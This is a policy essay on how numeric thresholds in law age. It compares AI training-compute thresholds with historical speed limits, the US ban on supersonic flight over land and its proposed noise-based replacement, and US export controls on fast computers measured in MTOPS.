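# Numeric thresholds in technology regulation: how they aged, and what that means for AI compute limits

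## What a numeric threshold does and how it goes out of date

A numeric threshold is a number in a law or regulation at which legal treatment changes. A speed limit is a familiar example. Governments have also set thresholds for the length of encryption keys, the speed of exported computers and the bandwidth of internet connections. Since 2023 they have set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. European Union law imposes extra duties above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked did so above 10^26.

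A numeric threshold is almost always set on a proxy, a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of a danger that is harder to measure. Speed limits use speed as a proxy for the risk of a crash, and compute thresholds use computation as a proxy for a model's potential to do serious harm. Over-inclusion means catching cases lawmakers did not want to catch, and under-inclusion means missing cases they did. Some of each is normal, but a threshold is miscalibrated when it no longer separates the cases lawmakers wanted to catch from the rest.

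### Why lawmakers use numbers

Lawyers call "Speed Limit 55" a rule and "drive safely" a standard. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which takes these examples from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, points out that driving above 55 is sometimes safe and driving below it is sometimes dangerous, yet the number is far easier to follow and enforce than the standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while judges or officials decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone has to work out what they require. If a rule costs R more to write than a standard and saves s on each use, it becomes cheaper overall after R/s uses, which is why numeric thresholds suit situations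 that thousands of people face every day. This advantage shrinks or disappears when a threshold goes out of date, because the lawmaker has to spend much of R again at every revision.

The classic example of the drawbacks of a numeric rule comes from Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), which imagines an official who wants airline pilots to retire once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. The official could ban flying after the sixtieth birthday, ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure, flying hours and many other factors. Diver judged such rules on transparency (do the words mean the same to everyone?), accessibility (can people apply them without great effort?) and congruence (do the results match the policy?). The age limit is transparent,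 but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" is open to dispute in every case. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem either. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with the ability to fly.

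US regulators set a fixed age limit for pilots, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, explained why that was defensible. When the aviation regulator adopted the rule, no test could measure individual decline well enough, and the regulator apparently judged the harm to older pilots small compared with the risk of crashes. A vaguer rule would also have required hearings and appeals. Another advantage is equal treatment. As Diver noted, a transparent rule settles in advance who counts as alike, so the outcome doesn't depend on who happens to be deciding. This is worth little if the dividing line makes no sense, as in his example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel.

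Writing on AI regulation describes the same trade-off. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) says that specific rules provide certainty and are easier to enforce, but warns that they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators use technical proxies sparingly and target uses and effects. Some laws use no proxy; US antitrust law, for example, declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. But a number is hard to replace when a developer must decide whether to file a report before training a model, because no one can observe the model's effects yet.

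### Caps, triggers, ceilings and floors

The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on what happens to those who cross it. A cap forbids anything beyond it, while a trigger imposes duties, such as a report or a safety assessment, without forbidding anything. A cap that covers too much keeps harmless products off the market, whereas a trigger that covers too much leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing, after which the regulator can drop the matter. A trigger that covers too little is arguably worse, because the regulator may never learn of the cases it missed. A licence requirement is formally a trigger, but it works as a cap if officials refuse every application.

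Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final the duties based on it should be. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, and closer tests to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They cite as a precedent the EU rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes stricter proposals, which add a second, higher threshold above which nobody could develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as work by an international safety consortium.

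A threshold can also be either a ceiling, such as a limit on the speed of exported computers, or a floor, such as a minimum length for encryption keys. As computers get faster, a fixed speed limit becomes stricter because it catches more ordinary machines, while a fixed minimum key length becomes laxer because faster machines can try more keys. Exporters notice right away when a limit has become too strict, since they lose sales, but people using a key that has become too short may not notice until somebody reads their messages.

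### What a compute threshold counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, but the two differ in the same way as the distance a car has travelled and its speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

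Developers can also estimate the total from the design of the model, before training starts. The usual rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model processes in training). For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass the EU's line after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

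There is less agreement about which computation to count than about how to calculate the total. The EU's text includes later stages such as fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model. Heim and Koessler would leave these stages out, partly because in 2024 they usually added only about 1 percent. That reason holds only while the share stays small. Neither approach counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts.

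### Four ways a threshold ages

Ordinary products can come to exceed a fixed threshold. In the 1990s, US officials had to raise their definition of a "supercomputer" repeatedly as commercial machines overtook it. Compute thresholds can have a similar problem as computation gets cheaper. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a threshold that once applied only to the richest companies gradually applies to smaller ones too.

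Meanwhile, models trained with less compute than the threshold can become dangerous, because better training methods (algorithmic progress) let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that this progress is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. Improvements made after training can also add a sudden gain, equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, according to the paper.

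These two kinds of ageing are hard to correct together, because raising the number spares small firms but lets more capable models through, and lowering it does the reverse. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that a compute threshold is likely to become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive soon. Heim and Koessler are less pessimistic, because more capable models are not necessarily more dangerous. Experience may show that models above the threshold are fairly safe, or society may get better at coping with them, and either would be a reason to raise the number.

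Changing a threshold's value doesn't help once the metric stops measuring what matters. A speed rating for single computers lost its purpose when buyers learned to link many ordinary machines into a cluster faster than the controlled ones. With AI, compute is already an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Developers can also move spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system, in which case an accurate count of training FLOP would no longer indicate the system's capability.

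Firms can also design products to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with chips for China after the US export rules of 2022. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How far firms can go depends on whether they can lower the measured quantity while keeping what customers pay for. Heim and Koessler think training compute is relatively hard to game because, with a given method, using less of it makes a weaker model, whereas a developer can make a model fail a test on purpose. But companies may still find inventive ways to count their computation, or outsource part of it.

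### How fast a threshold drifts

Steady ageing follows a simple formula. If the relevant quantity changes by a factor g each year, it has changed by g^t after t years. The threshold is off by a factor k when g^t = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

If a quantity grows 50 percent a year (g = 1.5), a threshold set on it is off by a factor of ten after 2.303 / 0.405, or about 5.7 years. If it triples each year (g = 3), that takes about 2.1 years. The published estimates for AI, all from 2024 or earlier, fall on both sides of that range.

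| What changes | Factor per year (g) | Years until off by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar (Heim and Koessler) | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Illustration | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Algorithmic progress (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Illustration | 3 | 2.1 |
| Compute in notable training runs (Heim and Koessler) | 4 | 1.7 |

A generous margin keeps a threshold current for less time than one might expect. If the quantity triples each year, setting the threshold ten times higher adds 2.1 years, and setting it a hundred times higher adds only 4.2. Choosing k requires judgement, because an error that is tolerable in a reporting trigger may be ruinous in a cap. The formula also assumes smooth change, so it does not account for new products designed to fall just below the threshold.

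If an amendment takes two years from proposal to taking effect, the regulated quantity will have changed by a factor of 2.25 at the slower illustrative rate and 9 at the faster one. A threshold drafted to fit the technology at the time of proposal will therefore be out of date when it takes effect.

### Who can change the number

Normally only the legislature can change a number in a statute. That is slow, because opponents have many chances to block a bill, but the result has more democratic authority and is harder to overturn in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts this with US agencies, which can revise their own regulations more easily, though the process is often still slow. An agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, publish the final text and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Getting to the final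 text takes from several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can let them issue a rule first and take comments later.

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency's threshold is most likely to survive a legal challenge where Congress has expressly told the agency to set it. Even then, the agency may be allowed to change the value but not the metric, in which case it could not fix a threshold whose metric has failed.

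The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under powers given in that law. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with California's AI statute, which requires only a reassessment. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year and recommend updates (text published by Counsel Stack, 2025).

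Legislators can also leave technical detail to a standards body, but this may not be fast. Heim and Koessler expected the technical standards for the EU's general-purpose AI rules to take months or years after the Commission asked for them. Indexing avoids the wait because a published formula adjusts the number automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that always stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Such a threshold would keep up with spending, but it would rise even as better methods made dangerous capabilities possible with less compute. They would still let regulators override the formula.

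The Institute for Law & AI lists the usual objections to letting agencies update definitions: companies cannot plan, officials may stretch their powers, and state agencies may lack the expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the underlying premise that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. The Institute's answer to the objections is fixed review dates, set procedures and proper resources. Fixed dates do seem to help. In a survey for the Administrative Conference, agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to meet. The length of the interval also matters. If the relevant quantity triples each year, a yearly review that actually resets the threshold keeps the drift to a factor of 3, while a review every five years lets it reach a factor of 243.

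## Speed limits, from 4 miles an hour to the supersonic ban

Speed limits for motor vehicles go back to 1861, long enough to show what happens to a cap when the machines it covers improve, when its purpose changes, or when a closer measure of the danger becomes available.

### British road limits, 1861 to 1934

The British Parliament set the first numeric speed limit for mechanically propelled road vehicles in 1861, at 10 miles an hour on public highways and 5 in any city, town or village. A driver who broke it faced a fine of up to £5, or £10 if he also owned the vehicle. The vehicles were heavy steam traction engines that shared the road with horses. Four years later Parliament cut the limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns (Grace's Guide, *1865 Locomotive Act*). The 1865 law is remembered as the Red Flag Act because someone had to walk ahead of the engine carrying a red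 flag, and 4 miles an hour is a brisk walking pace. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits.

French and German engineers then developed light motor cars in the 1880s and early 1890s, which British law treated as traction engines. People who hoped to build or sell cars in Britain, and enthusiasts such as Sir David Salomons, pressed for a change. Parliament responded in 1896 with a second threshold, based on weight. Vehicles under three tons became "light locomotives", free of the old restrictions but capped at 14 miles an hour. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, as published by vLex, excluded water, fuel and batteries from the weight, so a car could carry more of them without losing its status. It also let officials lower the speed cap by regulation, but only Parliament could raise it, as faster cars would soon require.

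Parliament raised the limit to 20 miles an hour in the Motor Car Act of 1903, after some members had argued for no limit at all. The Act also introduced vehicle registration and driver licensing, which made it easier to trace speeding drivers. It was due to expire at the end of 1906, which should have prompted Parliament to review the limit, but Parliament kept renewing the Act, and the 20 mph limit lasted until 1930. By then ordinary cars could go more than twice as fast, and drivers broke the limit so routinely that its critics said it was bringing the law into contempt. Parliament abolished the limit for cars more because of that argument than because it believed faster driving was safe.

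The gap lasted only a few years. In 1934, a year of record road casualties, the transport minister Leslie Hore-Belisha brought in a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas. It was 50 percent higher than the limit Parliament had just abolished, but it covered only the places where cars and pedestrians mixed. It didn't apply on open roads, where drivers had the most to lose from a low limit. The earlier increases had kept a single cap for village streets and empty country roads, and no one number could have suited both well.

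### A fuel limit that became a safety limit

Congress introduced the 55 mph limit in the United States to save fuel during the oil embargo that began in October 1973, not in response to improvements in cars. Speed limits had been a matter for the states, but a law that President Nixon signed in January 1974 denied federal highway money to states that allowed more than 55 mph. The law was an emergency measure, and the embargo ended that March.

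Road deaths fell sharply in 1974, however, and Congress made the limit permanent at the start of 1975. Safety became the main argument for a limit that legislators had chosen to save petrol. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the limit by comparing the years before and after. Fuel was scarce and expensive, the economy was in recession, and people drove less, which would have reduced deaths at any speed. Counting deaths per mile corrects for how much people drove, but not for the kind of driving they did. If they gave up late-night and holiday trips first, for instance, the remaining miles would have been safer even without the limit.

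Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. Because the limit's purpose had changed from saving fuel to safety, it was difficult to say whether 55 was out of date. The limit lost much of its point as a fuel measure when oil became cheap again, but its value for safety depended on how many lives it saved and how much travel time those lives were worth, not on the price of oil. A threshold that is wrong for its first purpose can be defensible for its second, but only if someone works out the case for the second, and being in force already was not such a case for 55.

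### Setting the limit from what drivers do

US traffic engineers have a method for keeping speed limits in line with how people actually drive. They measure car speeds on a road in free-flowing traffic, find the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit close to it, usually a multiple of 5. The reasoning is that most drivers judge a road sensibly, and that a limit far below the speed they choose turns ordinary people into offenders, as the British 20 mph limit did.

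Critics object that the method ratchets upward. If drivers respond to a higher limit by driving faster, the next survey will justify a higher limit still. How far this goes depends on how strongly they respond. Suppose the 85th-percentile speed is G miles an hour above the posted limit, and each extra mile an hour on the sign makes that speed rise by b. If engineers raise the limit to match the observed speed after every survey, the total increase approaches

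G + bG + b²G + ... = G / (1 − b)

for any b below 1. Take a road with a 40 mph limit and an 85th-percentile speed of 46, so that G is 6. If drivers ignore the sign (b = 0), the limit rises once, to 46, and stops. If b is 0.5 it ends at 52, and if b is 0.8 it ends at 70. These values of b are only illustrations, but they show that the objection is strong where signs influence drivers and weak where the shape of the road settles how fast people go.

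A deeper problem with basing speed limits on measured speeds is that drivers do not bear all of the risk of the speeds they choose. A survey of their speeds does not count pedestrians who have stopped crossing the road because the cars are too fast. In 2023, US federal guidance asked engineers to give more weight to a road's surroundings, users and crash history alongside the speeds they measure. Setting limits from measured speeds is a kind of indexing. Like any index built on the behavior of the people it regulates, it follows what they do, whether or not that has become more dangerous.

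### Mach 1 as a stand-in for noise

Since 1973 the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory without special permission. The limit is Mach 1, the local speed of sound, which is about 768 miles an hour at sea level at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and lower in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft above Mach 1 creates shock waves along its whole length. As these travel away, they merge into two abrupt pressure changes, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom.

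Americans had heard many sonic booms by the time the government acted. According to NASA, military jets flew supersonically over Atlanta, Chicago, Denver and other cities in the 1950s and 1960s while researchers studied the effects on buildings and public opinion. Concentrated tests over St. Louis in 1961 and Oklahoma City in 1964 showed that many residents would not tolerate regular booms. The pressure change in the Oklahoma tests reached 1.6 pounds per square foot (psf), the broadcaster KRDO reports. At the time, the government was backing a supersonic airliner for up to 300 passengers. Then in May 1968 a fighter broke the sound barrier 50 feet above the Air Force Academy in Colorado, blowing out 200 windows and injuring a dozen people. Within two months Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop standards for aircraft noise and sonic booms. Congress cancelled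 the airliner in 1971, and the ban took effect in April 1973.

The FAA knew that speed was a proxy for sonic booms. Its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency did not object to supersonic speed itself, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one. *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, a slide presentation by an FAA official (Scata, 2025), quotes the original reason for the ban: "inconclusive results of research concerning the effects of sonic boom". A limit of Mach 1 avoided both problems. An aircraft that stays below it makes no boom, so nobody had to decide how loud was too loud, and its speed is far easier to check than the pressure along hundreds of miles of ground.

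The first problem to appear with the speed limit over land was that it covered too little. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976, and people on the US coast heard booms from flights that had not yet reached US airspace. In 1978 the FAA added a rule for aircraft flying to or from US airports. They could exceed Mach 1 offshore only if the crew had flight limits that would keep booms from reaching the United States, or if the FAA had given special permission. The offshore rule therefore regulated the boom itself, while the rule over land still regulated speed.

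The ban became over-inclusive much later, because for decades hardly any aircraft could fly supersonically without an audible boom. NASA's history describes the 1973 rule as a fair assessment for its time. The ban closed most overland routes to Concorde and so limited its revenue, but Concorde was one of the aircraft the FAA meant to stop. In his order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blamed outdated rules for holding back supersonic travel for more than 50 years, but for most of that period the proxy worked as intended. It is harder to know whether manufacturers would have developed quiet designs sooner if they had been able to count on selling them.

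### What broke the link between speed and noise

Two techniques allow supersonic flight without a loud boom. One, Mach cutoff, relies on sound usually traveling faster in the warmer air near the ground. A shock wave heading down into that air bends upward, and if the aircraft flies at a suitable speed and height, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. Only a faint rumble reaches the ground, which NASA compared to background street noise. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

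The same physics limits how fast an aircraft can fly under Mach cutoff. In calm, standard conditions, sound travels at about 660 miles an hour at cruising height and about 760 at sea level. The sonic boom turns back before reaching the ground only if the aircraft is slower than the fastest sound speed below it, so the limit is roughly 760/660, or Mach 1.15. Wind and temperature shift this limit from day to day. A typical airliner flies at 550 to 600 miles an hour, so Mach cutoff could make overland flights about 30 percent faster, well short of the doubling that NASA hopes for.

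NASA's experimental X-59 takes the other approach, using its shape to keep the shock waves from merging. People below should hear a soft thump, which the magazine Aerospace America likens to a car door shutting about 20 feet away. The aircraft first broke the sound barrier in June 2026. NASA plans to fly it over several communities and survey the residents, which would give regulators the evidence they lacked in 1973 about how much noise people accept.

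The FAA had left a way for such evidence to emerge. From the start it could authorise individual supersonic flights, and Boom Supersonic flew its demonstration under one of these authorisations. The agency also said in 1973 that flight without a boom at the surface might one day be possible. But the original ban set no date for a review, and for decades the FAA's work on supersonic aircraft dealt mostly with their noise at airports. It proposed airport noise limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research, and proposed new ones in 2020 before turning to negotiations on an international standard, but none of this would have lifted the speed cap over land.

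### The replacement and its new number

On 6 June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and adopt an interim standard based on noise. The agency also had to propose permanent noise limits within 18 months, finalize them within 24, and set up a process to review them periodically as quieter aircraft appeared. The first deadline fell on 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

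Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure change at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about a fourteenth of the strongest Oklahoma booms. The FAA took this figure from two sets of measurements. In one, NASA flew aircraft in Mach cutoff and recorded the pressure at the surface. In the other, published in 1980, government researchers in New England used microphones and vibration sensors to detect faint secondary booms, which reach the ground after bouncing or bending through the upper atmosphere. They matched these booms to Concorde flights using airline schedules and radar. The FAA concluded that at 0.11 psf only the rumble and unheard secondary booms remained.

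The 0.11 psf limit therefore reflects what Mach cutoff can achieve rather than the point at which people start to mind the noise, which the FAA says it still lacks the data to determine. The proposal could thus become too strict fairly soon. A quiet aircraft like the X-59 would have to meet the same limit, and the agency would not permit a louder thump until research had shown what is tolerable, even if most people turned out not to mind it. A strict interim threshold is reasonable while the surveys are unfinished, provided that somebody revises it afterwards.

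Pressure is also still a proxy for annoyance. William Crossley, a professor of aeronautics at Purdue University, told Aerospace America that a simple pressure level cannot determine how annoying a flight will be, and suggested a decibel scale adjusted to human hearing. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than others, so two sounds with the same peak pressure can differ in loudness. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, thought a limit of 0.11 psf would probably protect the public until better data arrived, and welcomed the limit's coverage of secondary booms far from the aircraft. Both can be right, because a very low pressure limit can keep annoyance down even if pressure is a poor way to rank louder sounds. But regulators who later want to permit some audible noise will need a measure closer to what people hear.

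A limit on noise at the ground is closer to the harm than a limit on speed, but it is harder to apply. A pilot can read the Mach number from an instrument, but nobody can place microphones under every mile of a route. The FAA would first ask an operator to show, by measurement or modelling, that its flights can meet the noise limit, and then to show how it will keep to the limit in daily service. For Mach cutoff, that means forecasting the weather along the route, predicting how the shock waves will travel and holding the aircraft below a maximum speed that changes with conditions. The agency expects the first applicants to rely on flight tests and later ones on computer models validated by those tests. It declined to prescribe a single method so that better ones could be adopted without another amendment. In 1973 neither the models nor the measurements were good enough for such a system,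 so a cruder limit on speed was the practical choice.

The ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper described the proposal as pending. Public comments had closed eight days earlier. The order requires the FAA to propose permanent noise limits by 6 December 2026, and the agency aims to finish both those limits and this rule in mid-2027, according to its *Supersonic Flight* page. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would give the FAA a year to remove the barriers to overland supersonic flight, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to Greenberg Traurig. The FAA has decided not to wait for an international standard for noise in supersonic cruise, which is not due until 2031.

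### Why some limits lasted

Britain's 30 mph limit in towns has outlived several generations of cars. One explanation is that it tracks the human body, which does not improve, instead of the best available machine, which does. A simple calculation supports part of this. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and compares weak brakes (a = 3.5 metres per second squared) with brakes twice as strong.

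| Speed | Stopping distance, weak brakes | Stopping distance, strong brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 m | 15 m |
| 30 mph | 39 m | 26 m |
| 40 mph | 64 m | 41 m |

Doubling the strength of the brakes shortens the stop from 30 miles an hour by only a third, because the car still covers 13 metres before the driver reacts. On stopping distance alone, the better brakes would justify raising the limit only from 30 to about 39, and a higher top speed would not justify any increase. Even the extra 9 miles an hour would be hard to defend, since a car at 39 carries about 70 percent more energy into a collision than one at 30, and pedestrians are as easily injured as they were in 1934.

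The 1865 limit does not fit this explanation easily. Four miles an hour also matched the human body, as the pace of a person walking ahead of a traction engine. It became absurd within a generation, because once light cars no longer needed the walker, that pace had nothing to do with safety. Mach 1 is fixed by physics more firmly than any reaction time, yet it too stopped separating loud flights from quiet ones. A threshold therefore needs a stable connection to the harm as well as a stable reference point. Town speed limits have kept that connection because the harm is still a car hitting a person.

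Even in towns, human reaction times and injury risk do not determine the exact limit. Wales lowered its usual limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles an hour in 2023, although people's reactions and the injuries cars cause had not changed. The government had become less willing to accept risk in return for faster journeys. A limit is also more likely to last if obeying it adds little time to a journey. Town trips are short, so obeying a 30 mph limit adds only a few minutes. The old 20 mph limit also applied on long country roads, where drivers had far more to gain by ignoring it.

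The US limit of 250 knots (288 miles an hour) for aircraft below 10,000 feet also seems to suit its task, since traffic is dense at low altitude and slower flight gives pilots and controllers more time to keep aircraft apart. But it is weaker evidence than the town limit that such a number can last as machines get faster, because airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the jets of the 1960s. Cars became much faster while the 30 mph limit stayed in place. Compute thresholds have no similar basis, since no fixed human capacity or task corresponds to 10^25 operations.

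## Export controls on fast computers up to 2021

The US government required an export licence for computers above a speed threshold, which it used to identify militarily sensitive machines. Between 1994 and 2002 it raised the threshold from 1,500 to 190,000 million operations per second because ordinary computers kept catching up with it.

### Why officials sorted computers by speed

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Computers were a concern because nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and submarine detection all needed heavy calculation. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) called the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department.

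Until the mid-1980s, the United States required approval for nearly every computer sold to a communist country. Personal computers made that impossible, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them and nobody could track where they went. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. It then needed a way to separate mass-market computers from the ones it still hoped to control.

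From 1984, under an agreement between the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers of supercomputers, the two governments controlled about ten of the fastest models by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary. Congress demanded a public definition in 1988, and the Commerce Department first proposed the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, as the threshold. In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

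Engineers' workstations soon exceeded that threshold, including those made by Silicon Graphics. When President Clinton visited the company in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the US definition of a supercomputer in February 1994.

### How the MTOPS rating worked

Exporters calculated the rating from a machine's specifications instead of timing it on a real program. They could therefore rate any computer on paper, whatever software it would run. The instructions in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) have three steps. The exporter first finds the rate R, in millions of operations a second, of each "computing element", roughly each part of the processor that does arithmetic. The next step adjusts R for the word length WL, the number of bits in the numbers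 being handled:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation counts in full, because 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. The last step combines the elements, starting with the fastest:

MTOPS rating = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + ... + CₙTPₙ

The coefficient C is 0.75 for elements that share memory and can be much lower for elements with weaker connections.

TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model of Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer from 1999, at 2,775 MTOPS. The formula gives the same figure if, in every clock cycle, the processor does four 32-bit additions and four 32-bit multiplications in its vector unit, which was designed for multimedia, and one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication in its ordinary arithmetic unit. The rules treated additions and multiplications in the same cycle as separate elements, so the processor counts as having four elements.

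| Element | Operations per cycle | R | Word-length factor | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector additions | 4 | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 |
| Vector multiplications | 4 | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary additions | 1 | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Ordinary multiplications | 1 | 450 | 1 | 450 |

The G4's rating is 1,200 + 0.75 × (1,200 + 450 + 450) = 2,775. Without the vector unit, it would be 450 + 0.75 × 450, or about 790. Most of the rating therefore came from the vector unit, which was meant for images and sound and was little help with the high-precision calculations that worried the government.

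### From 1,500 to 190,000

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while exports to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could expect a refusal. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exports to military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and exports to all other buyers needed one above 7,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later changes. In 1997 Congress added a separate duty to notify the government of exports, which is covered in the last column of the table.

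| Date of rule | Civilian buyers, Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers, Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Higher notice level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 (supercomputer definition) | 1,500 (supercomputer definition) | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
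| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The official reason hardly varied. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement". Its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and the rule that followed (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002) both cited "rapid technological advances".

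The threshold rose from 1,500 in February 1994 to 190,000 in March 2002, a factor of about 127. That is almost exactly seven doublings in 97 months, or one about every 14 months. The 1994 figure is not quite comparable with the later ones, because at that time slower computers also needed licences for many destinations, and computers that met the supercomputer definition were subject to extra safeguards.

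Officials also raised the civilian threshold less evenly than the average suggests. They left it at 7,000 for three and a half years, then raised it 27-fold in the next 31 months, doubling it about every six and a half months.

### The Power Mac G4 and the 180-day wait

After the 1996 changes, sixteen IBM machines reached Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute, all without licences. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check afterwards how the buyer was using the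 machine. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days.

Officials could see that the 2,000 MTOPS level would soon cover ordinary computers. In a 1999 review (kept online by the Bureau of Industry and Security), the administration expected tens of thousands of machines to exceed it within months, and single chips to do so by early 2000. On 26 July 1999 Clinton told Congress that the level would rise to 6,500, but the change did not take effect until January 2000.

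Apple released the G4 on 31 August 1999. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* reported that the company could not ship it to China, Vietnam, Pakistan, much of the Middle East or the former Soviet Union. Apple advertised the restriction, announcing that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon" and that Pentium PCs were harmless (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*).

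The restriction was milder than the advertisement suggested. A civilian buyer in China did not need a licence for a computer rated at 2,775, because the civilian threshold was already 12,300. The G4 exceeded only the notice threshold and the stricter threshold for military buyers. Ten days' notice and a later inspection are reasonable for a single supercomputer but make little sense for a desktop that dealers sell by the thousand. Apple could export the G4 freely again once the threshold rose in January 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

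The 180-day wait accounts for only a small part of the delay. At the average pace of the whole series, a threshold falls behind by a factor of about 1.3 in 180 days, compared with a factor of 8 in three and a half years without a change. Revisions sped up after the White House promised to review the thresholds every six months, a commitment the Arms Control Association reported in 1999.

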